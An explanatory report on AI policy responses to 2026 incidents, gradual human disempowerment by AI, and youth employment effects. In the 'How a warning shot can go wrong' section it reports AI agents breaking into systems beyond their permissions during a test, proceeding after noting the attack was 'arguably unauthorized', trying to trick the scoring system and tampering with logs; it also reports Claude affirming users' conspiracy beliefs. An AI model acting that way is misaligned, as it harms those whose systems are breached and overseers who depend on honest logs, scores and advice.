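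Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing frontier AI development. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry agreement on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw less need for a general slowdown, but said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

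Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg then signed the White House accord with Elon Musk of xAI and the heads of Google and Nvidia. Companies that follow it have internal and external auditors assess safety, but nobody can enforce the accord. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump encouraged "self-policing" and resisted anything that could hold the industry back. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

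The announcement on China followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. It set up a channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents and opened a wider dialogue, but set no limits on either country. The channel could still help in an emergency, when one government needs to know whether an attack was deliberate.

### Why Congress had not passed a law

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). At the hearing on 30 September, Hawley announced a further bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Liability would suit the July break-in, as it suited the *Exxon Valdez* spill, because everybody knew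 whose agents had broken in.

Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate safety bill. According to a Semafor report relayed in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people familiar with their talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, over fears about AI. The resignation would not count as a focusing event under Birkland's definition because a resignation does no harm. Its influence alongside the break-ins fits O'Donovan's finding that a single event seldom opens a policy window.

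As with oil spills, members of Congress have not agreed on whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state laws. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. States have meanwhile kept legislating, so they would lose more if a federal law overrode theirs.

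Trump's position raises the number of votes needed, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone is present. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. A bill that Trump vetoed would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override.

Five months is also a short time in which to judge the response. Even the Oil Pollution Act, which drew on old bills, took seventeen months. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier. So far, though, the companies have made the main changes themselves and can reverse them. The two state laws were complete before most people had heard of the break-in.

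Some binding rules appeared in the autumn, but they concerned other parts of the AI industry. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, the large computer buildings that AI depends on. On 16 November, during a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips abroad. It isn't surprising that voters acted on data centres first, because they are noisy, use a lot of power and have locations known to their neighbours, while an agent that exceeds its permissions is much harder to see.

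### Public opinion before and after

Most Americans wanted caution on AI well before July. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development of AI, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked a similar question in September 2026, 73 per cent put safe and responsible development first and 23 per cent put staying ahead of the rest of the world first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The questions differ too much for the lower figure to show a decline in caution, but the results give no sign of a surge.

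The Reuters/Ipsos series is a better comparison because it repeats one question. The share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the series began in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about the same size, chance could produce a difference of almost 4 points.

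Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that opinion of AI was souring. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Some of that anger may have followed the break-in, but the trend covers nearly two years, and job losses were a common worry throughout.

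Support for AI rules was broad after the summer. A Quinnipiac University poll found in late September that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans differed more on how serious the danger was. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

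People also expect to benefit from AI, which limits what they will support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted companies to slow down, but very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the country needed it to compete and hoped it would lead to medical discoveries. The break-in met two of the three conditions, since it was salient and had an identifiable cause. The third, an available substitute, was only partly met, because the public sees slower development as an alternative to the present pace but sees no substitute for AI itself.

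The clearest sign of increased salience is a midterm exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, though, so voters angry about their electricity bills could have given the same answer without having heard of Hugging Face.

### The case that only a crisis will unlock cooperation

Four months before the break-in, researchers at Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, considered what an AI crisis might change. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The United States and China each want an advantage over the other, smaller countries need access to their technology, and international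 bodies cannot force anyone to comply. Regulators also have far less money than the largest cloud companies. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, while one estimate put those companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion.

A crisis could weaken these obstacles because leaders have to decide quickly, and those who would normally block a decision find it harder to. Wilkinson and colleagues name four factors that affect whether good rules follow. The first is framing, meaning whether people see a shared threat or an isolated failure. Second, someone whom others accept as legitimate must have the authority to act. Third, laws, forums or procedures for carrying out decisions must already exist, since crises rarely create these from nothing. Fourth, the main actors need enough common interest to keep the reforms in place after the emergency.

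The financial crisis of 2007–08 had all four. More than $2 trillion in assets disappeared, and the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at the same time. Experts understood how the losses spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to respond. Governments then strengthened an existing forum to create the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the new rules.

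WannaCry, malicious software that locked files for ransom, did damage on a smaller scale. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and forced it to cancel appointments and procedures. The new National Cyber Security Centre had the expertise to coordinate the response, and Britain afterwards centralized its handling of cyber emergencies. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction.

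Wilkinson and colleagues also credit WannaCry with clarifying what states may not do in cyberspace, but UN experts had developed those norms by 2015. At most, the attack gave governments a reason to take them more seriously.

The first case suggests that a response is more likely after a broad crisis that hurts every major power equally, and the second that it is more likely after a narrow one that specialists can manage without heads of government. Both responses depended on institutions that already existed, so the cases are better evidence for preparing than for the claim that only a crisis can bring about a response. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves mention an agreement that needed no crisis. In 2016 governments extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, using a draft that had been ready for years.

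The paper includes COVID-19 as a failure, which makes its choice of cases fairer. The pandemic was global and urgent but produced few lasting international rules, because governments disputed its origin, distrusted experts and blamed one another. By this account, countries are unlikely to cooperate after a crisis if its cause is in dispute or if they can blame particular actors for it.

The July break-in had few of the favourable features. It harmed mainly one company, and the president of the United States, where OpenAI is based, dismissed the wider danger. No public body had clear authority over what happened inside an AI company's tests. Wilkinson and colleagues would probably have expected national activity and little international agreement, which is largely what happened over the following five months. They had also recommended emergency channels between rival governments, and the US–China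 announcement was a step towards that.

### How a warning shot can go wrong

People may learn the wrong thing from an incident. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. That is harder to believe given the records OpenAI published four weeks later, in which an agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and the attack went ahead anyway. Greenblatt reports that agents also spent days trying to trick the scoring system and tried to tamper with logs.

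The agents were trying to get a better result on a test, not to hurt anyone, and OpenAI says that days of extra effort did not improve their score. Their aim matters for policy because making a test more secure does not change a habit that agents learned in training. Companies could improve test security and leave the training unchanged, much as the deaths at Bayway led to safer factories but not to safer petrol.

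Public knowledge of the break-ins also depends on who is allowed to investigate them. Two staff members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had limited their inquiry to 7–13 July, which excluded the signs in May and June. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and The Decoder reports that a full one could take weeks or months. Without such investigations, the public has to rely on AI companies, which it distrusts, for most of what it knows about these incidents.

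Politicians can use an alarm to speed up a race as easily as to slow it down. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress put billions of dollars into education within a year, and the government spent far more on science rather than trying to restrain the competition. Someone who fears China more than rogue agents can see the July break-in as proof that such agents would be valuable in a cyberwar. Trump already cites China as his reason for opposing limits on AI.

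Waiting for harm before acting allows avoidable damage, even when the lesson is clear. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but the health service had not installed it everywhere. There may also be fewer second chances with AI. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that July was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That is a personal judgement, and the incidents of the following months were further warnings. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it the way a company can pause its own.

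In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should build the means to halt AI development before they have the will to use them. They expect extinction if development continues on its present course, which many people would dispute. But the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI would also help against terrorism, so their proposal does not depend on that prediction. Wilkinson and colleagues also favor preparing in advance, but they call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would rather see governments act without a crisis.

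### Agents that exceed their permissions and people who lose influence

The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can act outside their permissions. A break-in has a date, a victim and usually a computer log, so investigators can find out whose agent it was and what it did. The proposed laws are designed for this kind of failure and would require companies to report incidents, keep a way to shut systems down and pay for damage caused by their agents' attacks.

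Gradual disempowerment could happen without any agent disobeying. A company could replace its staff with AI, and a ministry could come to rely on AI advice, while every system did what its owner asked, so there would be no incident to report. A kill switch would be of little use if the people entitled to press it depended on the system. Audits could help, but only if auditors checked how much people still decide as well as whether the AI follows instructions.

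Americans do worry about something close to this. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, compared with 73 per cent for AI hacking secure systems. Half of the respondents said AI was good for them personally. The question about decisions concerned individuals' dependence on AI, which is narrower than a loss of influence over the economy and the state. The poll also does not show what people would give up to prevent it.

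The new interest in AI safety could help with the slower risk of people losing influence if the House caucus and the Illinois auditors took up that risk. It could also draw attention away from that risk, as Love Canal did with oil spills, if a run of break-ins kept legislators busy with security while people's influence declined for other reasons.

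## Gradual disempowerment by AI: would anything set off a response?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many ordinary decisions to replace people with AI could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, which might lead to human extinction even if no AI system seized power.

They also ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer, "Not necessarily." They say that nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process, but they do not claim that people would fail.

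### Why societal systems serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it. They think the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without human work and thought.

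Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and the money people spend comes mainly from their work. About 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, a share that has stayed fairly steady for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. If AI takes over that judgement as well, less money will reach workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want.

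Culture also depends on people, since a belief or custom needs human followers to survive. One that badly harms its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how destructive a culture can become. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea might survive with few human followers.

States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse an order. Political scientists have found a partial exception in "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore give their citizens less attention. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to be tempted to do the same. It might also have an automated security force that never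 refuses an order and can stop protests before they grow.

### How pressure in one system weakens the others

Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, so these systems might correct each other. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread the damage. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI would have a similar reason to lobby, and more money to do it with as they grew.

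Fixing a problem in one system can also make another more fragile. Suppose AI does most paid work, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. Nobody is poor, but citizens depend on the state for income and the state no longer needs their taxes. If the government then regulates AI-made media to protect public debate, it gains power over what citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control of the government would reduce that danger, but whatever the media persuaded voters to believe would then have more influence on the government.

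This is the main reason for the answer "Not necessarily." People might notice that they were losing economic power, use the state to make up for it, and end up with less power over the state. The mechanism is plausible, but the examples show only that it can happen. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public places, despite the industry's money.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

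Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are prosperous, but most activity serves other purposes | People cannot afford land, energy or other necessities |
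| Culture | Human art and customs flourish at the margins of a mostly AI-made culture | People cannot follow the culture around them, or it works against them |
| State | Elections continue but decide less and less | The state treats people as a problem to manage |

For the relative kind, they give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work and reach larger audiences. Indigenous cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but have a marginal place in the states around them.

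Relative disempowerment would attract little attention. The economy might grow quickly, crime might fall and public services might improve. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, even wages rise at first and collapse only later. Someone who judged the change by their own pay would see an improvement early on, when it would be easiest to act.

Small losses of control may also be hard to see from inside an institution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice subtle reductions in human control until people had already given up their authority. An officer who approves almost every recommendation from an AI system is still formally in charge, and the approvals look the same in the records whether or not the officer considered each recommendation.

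Absolute disempowerment would be far easier to notice, since people know when they cannot afford food. But by then they might have few ways to respond. It therefore matters whether relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment, which the argument makes plausible but does not prove. If it does not, some people may reasonably prefer to be rich and less influential. Kulveit and colleagues would still consider this an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources to its own ends. That is a value judgement, and building a mass movement on it would be difficult while living standards were rising.

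### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

There is some evidence on whether people notice when they hand over their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

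They consider someone disempowered in a particular situation if the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, a person might ask an AI system for help with a public comment on a plan to clear a forest. That person could end up with a false belief about what grows there, adopt a view of the forest's worth that is not really their own, or submit a comment that does not express their position. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

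To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to rate the conversations. A smaller model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a check, over 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. Transcripts seldom show what a person did afterwards, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment.

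| What the researchers measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
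| Moderate or severe potential, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

The severe cases are rare, but 0.076 per cent of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. In some severe cases, Claude agreed with users that they were the target of a conspiracy. In others, users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and appeared to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

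The user ratings are the most direct evidence on salience. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average for interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or made judgments in ways that were not true to themselves. People seem to object when they recognize the harm, but their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they were harmed.

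Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated interactions between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The researchers cannot say why, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

These figures are approximate. Severe cases are so rare that wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 1,000 would produce more false cases than the total number of severe cases the study found. The data also come from a single company's product and cannot show how a person changes over many conversations.

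The study's larger limitation is that it concerns individuals, while gradual disempowerment concerns whole societies. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two could be linked through work. If people who rely heavily on AI outperform those who don't, more of the economy's output might come from teams whose work no longer reflects the values of their human members. The study does not test this, but it does make it harder to assume that people would notice they were losing influence and complain.

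### Many separate decisions and a costly alternative

It would also be hard to attribute the harm to a particular cause. A hospital might use AI to read scans, a ministry to draft rules and a teenager for company. Each would have a sensible reason, and none would intend to disempower humanity. As with antibiotic resistance, the harm would come from millions of small contributions added together.

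Still, only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, much as a few companies made CFCs, whereas antibiotics have many prescribers. Governments that want to limit the technology therefore know which companies to start with.

People may also assign blame without waiting for proof. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that whether AI caused a company's lay-offs matters less than whom the public holds responsible. Such blame could make mobilization easier than the complexity of the problem suggests, but it could also lead to the wrong remedy, as when Congress answered the Columbine shooting with the measures it had the power to pass.

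The alternative to AI is to keep people in the role, which is expensive. An AI system can work day and night, and its owner can copy it for the price of more computing power, while a person needs years of training. Employers must also follow rules on wages and safety that have few equivalents for AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that do not.

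The human substitute for AI may even get worse with time. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they will invest less in training for it, leaving fewer good people to hire later. The replacements for CFCs, by contrast, improved once companies expected a market for them.

A law that bound every company in a country would remove the disadvantage at home, but foreign competitors could still undercut them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies would then be the ones where people have the least influence. The ozone treaty dealt with a similar problem by banning trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. To copy that approach, governments would have to identify imports made with too little human involvement, but AI might be used to make almost every traded good, just as making almost any good emits greenhouse gases. The researchers therefore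 expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

A country could, however, let AI run its warehouses and still require people to judge criminal cases, write laws and command troops. The people who do this work are a small part of the workforce but have a large influence on everyone else. Keeping people in these jobs would be much cheaper than keeping people in every job, but they would have to do more than approve what an AI system had recommended.

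### A weaker public and weaker institutions

Unlike ozone loss, gradual disempowerment could weaken the people and institutions that would have to respond to it. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with software. Legislators who rely on AI to explain laws and draft new ones may find it hard to judge a proposal to restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process may "subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction".

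*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how gradual disempowerment might happen inside a government. Visible crises take money and staff away from long-term work. An economist who could forecast a slow danger keeps being pulled away to deal with the latest emergency, and eventually leaves. After enough departures, officials can no longer plan ahead, so they let AI systems make more of the decisions. The officials then get less practice at making decisions themselves, which makes it harder to take that role back from the AI systems.

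In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data about real governments, so they are not a forecast. But Britain's decision to close the Fleming Fund and spend more on defence resembles the early steps in the simulations. One proposed remedy is a constitutionally protected prevention budget that ministers could not spend on the latest crisis.

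If the argument is right, when people become alarmed matters as much as how alarmed they become. Their ability to act might shrink while their awareness of the problem grows, so a response would be possible only if enough people became concerned while they could still act.

Dependence on AI is not necessarily fatal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence combined with a permanent lack of realistic ways to restore it. On this definition, a society could hand over a great deal of work to AI, regret it, and recover, as long as people could still challenge decisions and change the rules. Monitoring those abilities would be more useful than counting the tasks that AI performs.

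### Slow erosion that ends in a sudden collapse

Gradual disempowerment might still end in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI system causes an abrupt disaster, from an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until an event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. That event could be fairly modest, because society would already be so weakened.

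She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fake but convincing media make public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. There are partial recoveries, but the overall trend is towards greater fragility.

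Kasirzadeh's comparison to a boiling frog fits her scenario poorly, because attacks on power grids and mass unemployment would alarm people long before the collapse. The danger is that governments would treat each as a separate emergency, restoring the power or paying the unemployed without addressing the growing fragility. That is close to a creeping crisis with frequent precursor events. Companies responded to data theft in a similar way, paying fines and improving security but continuing to collect more data.

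Kasirzadeh's model would produce many alarms, including a very loud one at the end, when it would be too late to help, whereas under the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, people who stayed comfortable might never have a reason for alarm. Neither account includes an estimate of its likelihood, and Kasirzadeh presents the timing in hers as purely illustrative.

### Why people might notice and resist

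"Gradual" in this debate means slower than a sudden AI takeover, which could still be fast compared with earlier threats. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's very pessimistic estimate, but it shows how short the period could be.

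A faster decline is easier to see. If labour's share of income fell by half over 30 years, someone comparing each year with five years earlier would see a fall of about 11 per cent, compared with about 29 per cent if the same decline took ten years. Since the share has been fairly steady for a century, either fall would stand out in the statistics, and the faster one would be hard for ordinary workers to miss.

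The model in which wages first rise also supports this objection. In it, wages collapse before automation is complete, so employers would still need people for some tasks then. Workers might be angry and still have some bargaining power.

People could also vote. Their votes would still count legally if they lost their jobs, and those affected would be a majority, unlike patients scattered across hospital wards. Americans voted to restrict data centres in November 2026 without waiting for a disaster. However, voters might ask for money instead of influence. A government that paid everyone generously could win elections for years while people lost control over its decisions. But voters could also demand part-ownership of AI companies, or that humans decide matters that affect them, and the argument doesn't show that they wouldn't.

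Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most detailed case that people would resist. He criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that technology drives society while people stay passive. In his view, the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, although people have often reacted to a technology in ways that slowed or redirected it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

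He also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger regulation and worker protection than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over its companies. These differences weaken the claim that disempowerment would be global. They could also help people notice the loss, because those who had lost influence could compare their country with one where people had kept it. That comparison would partly make up for the difficulty of remembering how things used to be.

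Jedlička suggests that the response could come before the threat. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which expectations of very powerful AI change politics enough to redirect the technology. A prediction of disempowerment might then help prevent it.

His criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether societal systems would restrain each other, and give reasons to doubt it. They also briefly discuss revolution. His historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works, since he acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also concedes that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. So he makes a good case that people would react, but a weaker one that they would react early enough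 or usefully.

AI itself might help people notice that they are losing influence. Anyone could ask an AI adviser whether this was happening, and it could examine more laws, budgets and company records than any journalist. AI might also help people organize. Kulveit and colleagues propose developing better forecasting tools, as well as AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with automated competitors.

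Whether such advice would help depends on what companies train their systems to do. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. They also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. An adviser trained this way might reassure a user who wanted reassurance. Companies could train for candour instead, but expert advisers have warned about antibiotic resistance for decades, and their warnings alone did not bring about mobilization.

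### Whether systems abandon people they do not need

The premise that societal systems serve people largely because those systems need them is also open to dispute. Rich countries spend heavily on retired people and care for people with severe disabilities who may never earn a wage. Affection, law and a sense of justice evidently help sustain support for people even when there is no economic need for them.

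A defender of the premise could reply that retired people vote, and that most workers have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. The people who receive care also live among others whom the economy still needs. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because no country has yet had to decide how to treat a population when its economy needs almost nobody.

Owning AI might also protect people. If citizens held shares in the AI companies and the systems did what their owners asked, people could stop working and still direct the economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership is not enough during rapid growth, because England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. This example is a fair warning about losing relative influence, but it is weaker evidence of absolute disempowerment,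 since many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations.

Ownership could also remain with a small group. Most people would then lose influence to other people rather than to machines. This might be just as bad for them, but it would be more likely to provoke a response, because they would know whom to blame.

Rentier states are the closest thing to a test of the premise, and not all of them support it. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and has remained a democracy. It still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so it is not a full counterexample. It also had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived, which suggests people have a better chance of keeping their influence if they secure it while others still need them.

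## Job losses, indicators and agreed thresholds in place of a sudden event

If people's influence depends partly on employers needing their work, employment figures might give early warning that this need is shrinking. An indicator can draw attention without a disaster if it changes fast enough, as COVID-19 case counts did. The clearest change so far is in young people's employment, and economists disagree about its cause.

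### The employment gap for young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks, and divided the ranking into fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths. It grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The gap is therefore

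1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19 per cent

The exposed group is 19 per cent smaller than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Someone looking at total employment would miss this. Employment rose by about 6 per cent across the whole sample, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

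The gap also opened because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Lay-offs happen on a known date, and the people laid off know they have lost their jobs. An applicant who is turned down can seldom tell whether the reason was software, a better candidate or a weak economy. Base pay hardly changed, so the young people who found work had little reason to notice anything wrong.

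Close to half of American workers use AI, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, but that does not show that AI is replacing anyone. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly worked with it on tasks. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which linked surveys of AI use to official employment records, found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared.

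The size of the gap is also uncertain. It roughly halves when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was also much smaller in a large government survey, at 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024 compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The survey figure is imprecise enough to be consistent with no gap.

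### The dispute over AI and remote work

The main rival explanation is that companies find it harder to train and supervise beginners who work from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025, and found that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do at home. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

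AI and remote work each seemed to explain the fall in junior hiring when they were tested separately. In occupations with much higher exposure to either one (two standard deviations), the junior share of new hires fell by around 5 percentage points. When the two were tested together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level that chance could explain. Companies and regions that had actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

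The timing helps their case. The junior share of new hires in the four countries was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* on the blog forklightning.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test as closely as they could with payroll data and still found that exposure to AI predicted fewer junior hires. They also found a gap among young workers in jobs that people cannot do from home, which remote work does not easily explain. The other team used online profiles and job advertisements and measured seniority differently, so neither result clearly refutes the other.

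Other researchers are similarly divided. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites American and British studies that found weaker hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs from 2022. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates for the weaker hiring. That explanation looks weaker now, because the gap kept widening after rates peaked, and adjusting for exposure to interest rates barely changes it.

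Remote work probably explains at least some of the early decline, since generative AI was not yet in wide use. It explains less well why the gap kept growing into 2026, which Lambert and Schindler's data do not cover. The two causes may also be connected, because some research suggests companies that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the Stanford researchers say they cannot yet answer definitively whether AI is responsible.

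### Why a disputed cause weakens the warning

The remedy depends on the explanation. A government can wait for interest rates to fall if they are to blame, while employers can change how they train people if the cause is remote work. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI* calls for a redesign of hybrid work. Lambert and Schindler are optimistic about their finding because they consider the problems of remote work manageable, whereas AI would require "more dramatic policy remedies". The finding therefore gives politicians who would rather not restrict AI a defensible reason to choose the milder remedy.

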